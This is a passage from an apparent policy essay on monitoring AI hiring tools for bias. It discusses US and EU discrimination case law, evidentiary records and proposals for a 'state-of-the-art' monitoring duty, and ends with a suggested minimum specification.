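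The Supreme Court accepted that ratios this low were enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. But it held, by five votes to four, that they didn't give the city a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would lose such a claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, and it had neither.

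An alert alone is therefore a weak justification for overturning results, however low the ratio, and what the employer learns during the investigation matters more. The logistics company found a criterion that the job didn't require and had applicants rescored without anyone who had passed losing their place, whereas New Haven took away results that successful candidates had already earned.

These differences make the company's position much safer, but some risk remains. The company began its review because of a gap between men and women. If a court applied the same reasoning to sex, the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to neutral changes that aim to alter the racial balance could apply to the company's decision. The company's best evidence would be the manager's note, written at the time, that the job didn't require unbroken employment. Changing a tool for future applicants is also safer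 than undoing results people already have.

### The burden of proof in the European Union

EU discrimination law helps claimants who can't see how an employer made its decision. In civil cases about sex, race, age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it didn't discriminate. For indirect discrimination, it can do so by showing that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary.

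The idea comes partly from *Danfoss* (1989), a case about a Danish company that paid individual supplements on top of basic wages. Women's average pay was 6.85% lower than men's, and employees couldn't tell how the company set the supplements. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system isn't discriminatory.

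A lawyer could make the same argument about an unexplained screening tool with a lower pass rate for women, because in both cases the person affected sees only the result. But *Danfoss* required figures, which a rejected applicant normally doesn't have.

*Meister* (2012) shows how hard it can be for a rejected applicant to get evidence from an employer. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same type of job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person the company had hired. The Court of Justice held that EU discrimination law gave her no right to that information. But a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that suggest discrimination, along with her undisputed qualifications and the lack of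 an interview. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim the following year.

Refusing to disclose selection rates may therefore count against an employer, but it doesn't automatically shift the burden of proof. An employer that has monitored the tool can provide the figures. If it hasn't, it can truthfully say that it has none, and it is unclear how much a court would hold that against it, since the AI Act imposes no express duty to compare groups.

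Statistics have played a smaller part in European cases than in American ones. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court didn't think this difference was enough on its face, but said that a smaller disparity could count if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. Regular monitoring is well suited to showing whether a disparity has lasted in this way.

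Courts can also find indirect discrimination without figures, by examining a rule's likely effect. In December 2020, a court in Bologna did this in a case against the delivery company Deliveroo, which ranked riders lower if they cancelled a shift late, whatever their reason, and so disadvantaged those who went on strike. This method works if the court can identify the rule. It is harder to apply to a model that combines hundreds of features, where outcome data may be the only practical evidence.

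### What makes a record credible

Applicants in the United States can generally use an employer's own reports as evidence against it. An employer that offers the same reports in its defence may have to show that it made them around the time of the events they describe, as a regular part of its business. Reports from routine monthly monitoring meet that test more easily than a study ordered after someone sued.

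A report is easier to defend if the employer wrote down its alert rules before it saw any results and dated every later change. In the October update example, a company that chose the reporting period after seeing the results could report an impact ratio of 0.96 instead of 0.60, and a competent expert for the applicants would point this out.

The number of applications in the log should match the number the recruitment site received. To show that nobody has edited a month's log later, the employer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file and give it to an outside party. Changing even one entry would produce a different fingerprint. A matching fingerprint therefore proves that the file hasn't changed since, but not that it was complete to begin with.

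The age claim covers a period that began more than three years before Workday bought HiredScore in 2024, and Lin later included applicants assessed by HiredScore's features. A single average for the whole period would mix different products. If the log identifies the version that produced each score and the vendor has kept the old versions, an expert can separate the scores by version and rerun each version.

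A neutral expert can examine the raw data under a court's confidentiality order and repeat the calculation without giving either side all the data. HR Dive reports that the court in *Mobley* used a similar compromise in August 2025, when it had Workday give an outside administrator the list of employers that had switched on its AI features. Workday had objected that naming its customers would harm its business.

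Access to ethnicity data is harder to preserve in the EU, because Article 4a of the AI Act requires employers to delete it once they have corrected a bias. If an outside body checks the totals before the deletion, a court will not have to rely on the employer's word alone. An employer that expects a lawsuit should get legal advice before deleting any of the data, since it may be evidence.

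## Should the law demand "state-of-the-art" monitoring tools?

A court can use only the records that someone kept, and the law mostly lets employers and vendors decide how well to monitor. A law could instead require "state-of-the-art" monitoring tools, so that the requirements would become stricter as methods improve. On its own that would be a poor rule, because few employers monitor hiring tools, so there is little established practice to define "state-of-the-art". A list of minimum measurements and records, with someone responsible for updating it, would work better.

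### What the phrase means in law

A fixed rule such as "calculate each group's impact ratio once a year" will require the same thing in 2036 as it does today. A state-of-the-art duty requires an employer to adopt better methods once they are established, without a new law.

EU law often uses the phrase "state of the art", especially for products and the environment, but has no binding general definition of it, as Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022) point out in *SMART*, a paper on judging whether software is mature enough to use. German law, by contrast, distinguishes three levels of technical duty, which *AI at work* (2021) attributes to the Federal Constitutional Court. The table's last column shows what each level might mean for monitoring a hiring tool.

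| Level | Meaning | Possible example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most experts accept the method and it has proved itself in practice, though better ones may exist | Impact ratios with a significance test |
| State of the art | The method is advanced and there is good evidence that it works in practice | Comparisons within each job, corrected for repeated checks |
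| State of science and technology | The method reflects the latest research, even if nobody can yet use it in practice | A new sequential test that no product includes |

"State of the art" doesn't mean the newest method, and it usually allows for cost. Kumari and colleagues compare it with "best available techniques" in EU pollution law, which must be economically and technically viable for the industry concerned.

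Article 8 of the AI Act already contains such a standard. High-risk systems must meet the act's technical requirements "taking into account" their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (European Commission, *Article 8*, July 2026 version). Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that the risk a vendor may leave in place must shrink over time. A bias that nobody knows how to remove may be acceptable today, but not once a practical remedy exists.

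Article 8 covers requirements for the system itself, such as risk management and logging. The employer's duty to monitor (Article 26) and the vendor's duty to monitor after sale (Article 72) are elsewhere in the act. A vendor's monitoring still feeds into its risk management, so Article 8 should have some effect on that monitoring. For employers, a duty to use state-of-the-art monitoring would be new.

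The EU's data protection law strikes a better balance. *Article 32 Security of processing* requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing, so a bank and a bakery can comply in different ways. In Article 4a of the AI Act, "state-of-the-art" also describes security and privacy measures, not the quality of bias measurement. An employer could protect its ethnicity data with excellent encryption and still calculate a useless statistic from it.

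### What FINDHR and the civil rights groups have proposed

The FINDHR project has published a toolkit for policymakers, *Just Hiring! How to counter discrimination in AI-assisted recruiting*. One of its chapter titles describes monitoring with sensitive data as both a necessity and "a real dilemma". *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment*, a summary by WIDE+, a feminist network that took part in the project, calls for "mandatory, systematic testing, independent auditing, and ongoing monitoring" throughout a tool's life. It also recommends defining intersectional discrimination, such as discrimination against migrant women, in law so that audits have to look for it.

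Keita reports that a panel at FINDHR's closing conference in October 2025 recommended standardising equality monitoring and regularly updating policies as technology changes. Under this approach, policymakers would revise the rules, whereas a state-of-the-art duty would require employers and vendors to keep up with the technology themselves.

The most detailed American proposal is the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022), which the centre wrote with the American Civil Liberties Union and four other groups. It covers any automated or standardised assessment that a vendor sells or that an employer uses on at least 100 workers a year, including a paper multiple-choice test. Its main requirements are:

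- **Audits.** An independent auditor, licensed by the enforcement agency, examines the tool before use and at least once a year afterwards, separately for each job at each employer. The auditor uses at least one test of statistical significance and one measure of the size of the gap.
- **Stopping.** If an audit finds an adverse impact, the employer stops using the tool until someone has eliminated the impact, or shows that no other valid method discriminates less.
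- **Shared responsibility.** The vendor and the employer are both responsible for the audits. They can divide the work by contract, but neither can sign away its duty.
- **Approval.** An employer gets the agency's permission before using an automated tool for a particular job.
- **Records.** Both companies keep the data and code that a later audit would need for five years, or for as long as the tool is in use if that is longer.

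Some of this proposal's requirements would become more demanding over time. A tool would count as valid only if it met the "contemporary standards of social science" at the time the employer used it, and the agency would update its rules as technology and test validation advance. A correlation between a trait and job performance wouldn't be enough without an explanation of why the trait should matter. The groups cite a résumé screener that identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the best predictors of performance.

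None of these proposals calls for "state-of-the-art" monitoring tools. They would require monitoring or audits, and the civil rights groups would let some of the criteria change as the science develops.

The civil rights groups' proposal is stronger than New York's law, but it might be impossible to run at scale. The pymetrics study covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers, so if all of them were in use at once, a single vendor's customers would need 1,746 audits a year. The stopping rule is also very demanding, because an employer can compare its tool with five alternatives but can hardly prove that no sixth would be fairer. The proposal also relies heavily on an active enforcement agency. The EEOC has since retreated from disparate-impact cases, so a state agency is now the more realistic candidate.

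### Why a rising duty is attractive

**Fixed formulas can miss problems that experts already know about.** An impact ratio can be a perfect 1.0 even when a tool ranks every shortlisted man above every shortlisted woman. New York's audits apparently still compare scores with the median, although researchers pointed out that method's flaw in 2023. Under a duty that rises with the state of the art, an employer that knew about such a flaw couldn't defend itself by saying it had used the official formula.

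**Employers can't easily judge what vendors tell them.** No independent study has compared the main monitoring tools on the same hiring data. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, found tools for auditing recruitment software "often inadequate" for ensuring compliance with UK equality law (*Artificial intelligence in hiring*). A legal benchmark could give buyers something definite to ask for, but it would have to say more than "state of the art", since any vendor could claim that.

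**Good records help rejected applicants and careful employers.** An employer that measures its results creates evidence that applicants can use against it, while a competitor that measures nothing has less to disclose. Requiring all employers to monitor their tools would remove much of that disadvantage and give those with fair tools the figures to show it. This is the best argument for requiring monitoring, but it supports a fixed minimum standard just as well as one that rises with the state of the art.

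### Objections and replies

#### The standard is too vague

In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) call the meaning of "state of the art" vague "to the point of being circular". The Commission's draft definition referred to a developed stage of technical capability and excluded research that is still experimental. The definition didn't settle whether technical standards must follow the state of the art or determine it.

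They use medical devices to show how such a requirement can go wrong. EU rules required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let them consider cost. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about how much risk reduction was enough. Some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. An employer might similarly reject a better monitoring tool because of its price and leave that reason out of its file, even though a court would want to know it.

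Courts routinely apply open standards such as "reasonable care", so a defender could argue that they can apply "state of the art" too. Teichmann suggests asking what competent peers would do at present. This works in fields with an established practice, such as building or medicine. In hiring, few employers publish any results, and no monitoring tool's documentation describes a correction for repeated checks. A duty to match peers would therefore require very little, while a duty to use the best available method might require an employer to build something it can't buy. Lawmakers would have to choose between these meanings, and they would then be writing a specification instead of an open standard.

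#### Small employers can't afford it

A monitoring service priced at $12,000 a year would cost 40 cents per applicant for an employer with 30,000 applicants a year and $40 per applicant for one with 300. The small employer would also get less for its money. If half its applicants were men and half were women, it would need almost six years to reliably detect a gap between pass rates of 30% and 24%, whatever software it bought.

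The law can allow for this by taking cost into account, as Article 32 does. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend using the factors that courts weigh in negligence cases: how likely and how serious the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity. The AI Act's final wording requires vendors to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost, though Teichmann reads it as not requiring measures whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A monitoring law should state the cost limit explicitly, because otherwise small employers will have to guess at it and the cautious ones will spend too much.

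#### Experts disagree about what to measure

A tool can pass qualified men and women at the same rate and still have an impact ratio of 0.73. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds and how to match fairness measures to the law among the open challenges. Technical committees may not resolve these challenges. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that the coming European standard on accuracy will leave the main value judgements open. Choosing a measure of fairness is at least as political as deciding how accurate a model must be.

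But experts disagree much less about how to count. Hardly any statistician would defend leaving out rejected applicants, reporting a ratio without the number of people it is based on, or testing every week without allowing for false alarms. A law could require sound counting now and have employers report more than one measure of fairness where they have the data.

#### Sellers would define the standard

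Companies that sell monitoring tools would have a strong interest in a law requiring their product, and they can pay staff to attend standards meetings. Equinet takes part in the European committee on AI standards as one of the few members with a human rights perspective. Keita reports that the time and expertise required make it hard for civil society groups to join.

Requiring a result instead of a type of product would reduce this influence. For example, the law could require a monitor to catch a fall in women's pass rate from 30% to 21% within a month at least 80% of the time, for an employer with 500 male and 400 female applicants a month. It could also allow no more than one false alarm every three years on average when the hiring tool is fair. A spreadsheet that compares men's and women's pass rates each month, and raises an alert when women's is lower by at least 1.96 standard errors,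 would pass. It would have an 87% chance of catching the fall and would raise a false alarm about every 40 months. The AWS service described earlier, with an allowed range of five points, would fail because it would catch the fall only about 28% of the time.

#### Monitoring could replace fixing the tool

A duty to monitor does little good unless employers must also act on the results. Under New York's law, an employer could buy an excellent monitor, see its hiring tool's impact ratio stay at 0.60 and do nothing.

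Even that isn't enough for some tools. If software infers personality from facial expressions, equal pass rates don't show that those expressions predict who would be good at the job. The Center for Democracy & Technology and its partners would prohibit tools that analyse personality, facial movements, tone of voice or emotional state. Whether or not such a broad ban is right, lawmakers should first decide whether a type of tool is acceptable at all, because monitoring can make a bad tool look respectable.

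### Four alternatives

Lawmakers have at least four other ways to improve monitoring. The table compares them on the objections above.

| Alternative | Clarity | Cost to small employers | Who chooses the measures | Sellers' influence | Pressure to fix or drop a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum technical specification | High, until it is out of date | Moderate, unless the law exempts them | Lawmakers or a regulator | Moderate, through lobbying | Strong only if it includes a duty to act |
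| Recognised European standard | Moderate | Mostly indirect, through vendors' prices | A standards committee, or each vendor if the committee leaves it open | High | Depends on the standard |
| Legal protection for employers who monitor and correct | Depends on what qualifies | Low, because it is optional | Whoever approves the qualifying methods | High if a seller's certificate qualifies | Strong if protection requires a real correction |
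| Duty on vendors | Clear about who acts, less so about what they do | Shared among customers | The vendor, unless the law specifies | High, because vendors check their own products | Strong for the model, weak for employers' settings |

**A minimum specification** would list the records, calculations and deadlines. Employers would know what to do and regulators could easily check that they had done it, but the list would go out of date. The federal Uniform Guidelines date from 1978, and the civil rights groups call them outdated. The law should set a date for each review, because a promise that an agency will update its rules isn't enough.

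A recognised European standard would save vendors from justifying their own methods in detail (*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026). Independent consultants check each standard against the law. Such standards should offer solutions "in line with the state of the art", according to *Recital 121* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Technical standards may still lag behind the state of the art. Under German law, a technical standard is generally presumed to reflect the accepted rules of technology, a level below the state of the art. Kumari and colleagues describe a similar problem with data protection certificates, because the certifying body doesn't have to check constantly whether the certificate holder is keeping up. A vendor could therefore follow a listed bias standard and be presumed to comply with the act while using a method that experts had already improved on.

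**Legal protection** would address employers' fear of creating evidence against themselves. An employer that used an approved method and promptly corrected any problems it found might, for instance, be exempt from punitive damages. Broader protection would be hard to justify. If a company took three months to find a fault, the people it rejected in that time lost the same opportunities whether or not its monitor was approved. At the other extreme, under the civil rights groups' proposal, even the agency's advance approval of a tool wouldn't reduce an employer's liability, and the employer couldn't mention the approval in court. California's approach is more sensible than either, because a court can consider how good the testing was and what the employer did about the results.

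**A duty on vendors** gives the monitoring to the companies with most of the technical knowledge. If a vendor spends $60,000 a year on monitoring for 50 customers, each customer's share is $1,200, a tenth of the price in the earlier example. The vendor can also spot a fault that affects several employers. WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025) describes the InfoJobs dashboard, which suggests that a recruitment platform can monitor for bias in the groups whose data it holds.

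But if the duty fell on vendors alone, an employer could choose a harmful cut-off and leave the vendor responsible for a problem it often couldn't see. Joint responsibility, which the civil rights groups propose, better reflects the facts. Their proposal would also protect employers with fewer than 15 full-time workers from liability for a vendor's unlawful acts if the vendor knowingly sold them the tool.

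The best choice is probably a minimum specification that binds both vendors and employers. A European standard could supply the technical detail, provided that following it doesn't excuse a known disparity. Any legal protection for following the standard should cover penalties at most, and should not limit rejected applicants' claims.

### What a workable duty would have to specify

A law along these lines could avoid the phrase "state of the art" altogether, or define it through the review in point 8:

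1. **Who is responsible.** The vendor and the employer share the duty. The vendor monitors the model and supplies the software for counting, while the employer supplies outcomes and answers for its own settings. An employer with fewer than 15 workers only has to supply outcomes and follow the vendor's warnings.
2. **What they record.** They log every application, including those rejected automatically, with the tool's version and settings. They keep the log for five years.
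3. **What they measure.** They compare selection rates at the software's stage for each job, and exposure if the tool ranks people. They cover sex, age and, where the law permits, ethnicity and disability. Each result includes the number of people, the share whose group is unknown and a margin of error.
4. **When they measure.** They check each update before using it. Jobs with several hundred applicants a month get a monthly check. Smaller jobs get one over a longer period or together with similar jobs, with the comparison still made within each job.
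5. **How well the monitor must work.** It passes a published test with known faults, which sets a minimum detection rate and a maximum rate of false alarms.
6. **What they do after an alert.** They begin an investigation within ten working days. If a criterion causes the gap and the job doesn't require it, they remove it, restore an earlier version or stop using the tool within 30 days, and reconsider the people it affected.
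7. **Who checks.** An independent auditor reviews the log and the response to each alert every year. The regulator assigns the auditor, so that a vendor can't choose a lenient one, and publishes a summary.
8. **How the duty rises.** Every two years, a panel reviews the requirements. It includes statisticians, equality bodies and workers' representatives, and nobody on it may sell monitoring services. A new method becomes compulsory only if independent tests on hiring data show that it works, at least two suppliers or a free library offer it, and the benefit justifies the cost. Employers and vendors then have a year to adopt it.
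9. **What compliance proves.** A court can count it in the employer's favour when setting penalties, but it is no defence to a claim that the tool discriminated.

The numbers are starting points. A regulator should try them, especially the deadlines and the detection test, on real hiring records before making them binding.

EU lawmakers would have to add an express duty for employers to compare results by group, because Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but creates no obligation. They would also have to say whether an independent body may handle the data. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reports that Members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission for firmer rules on algorithms in recruitment and staff management. Those rules could include the duty.

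In the United States, a state is more likely than Congress to pass such a law. Its wording on corrections would need particular care, because a requirement to reach a certain ratio could push employers into adjusting scores by race or sex. A requirement to remove criteria that the job doesn't need is much easier to defend.
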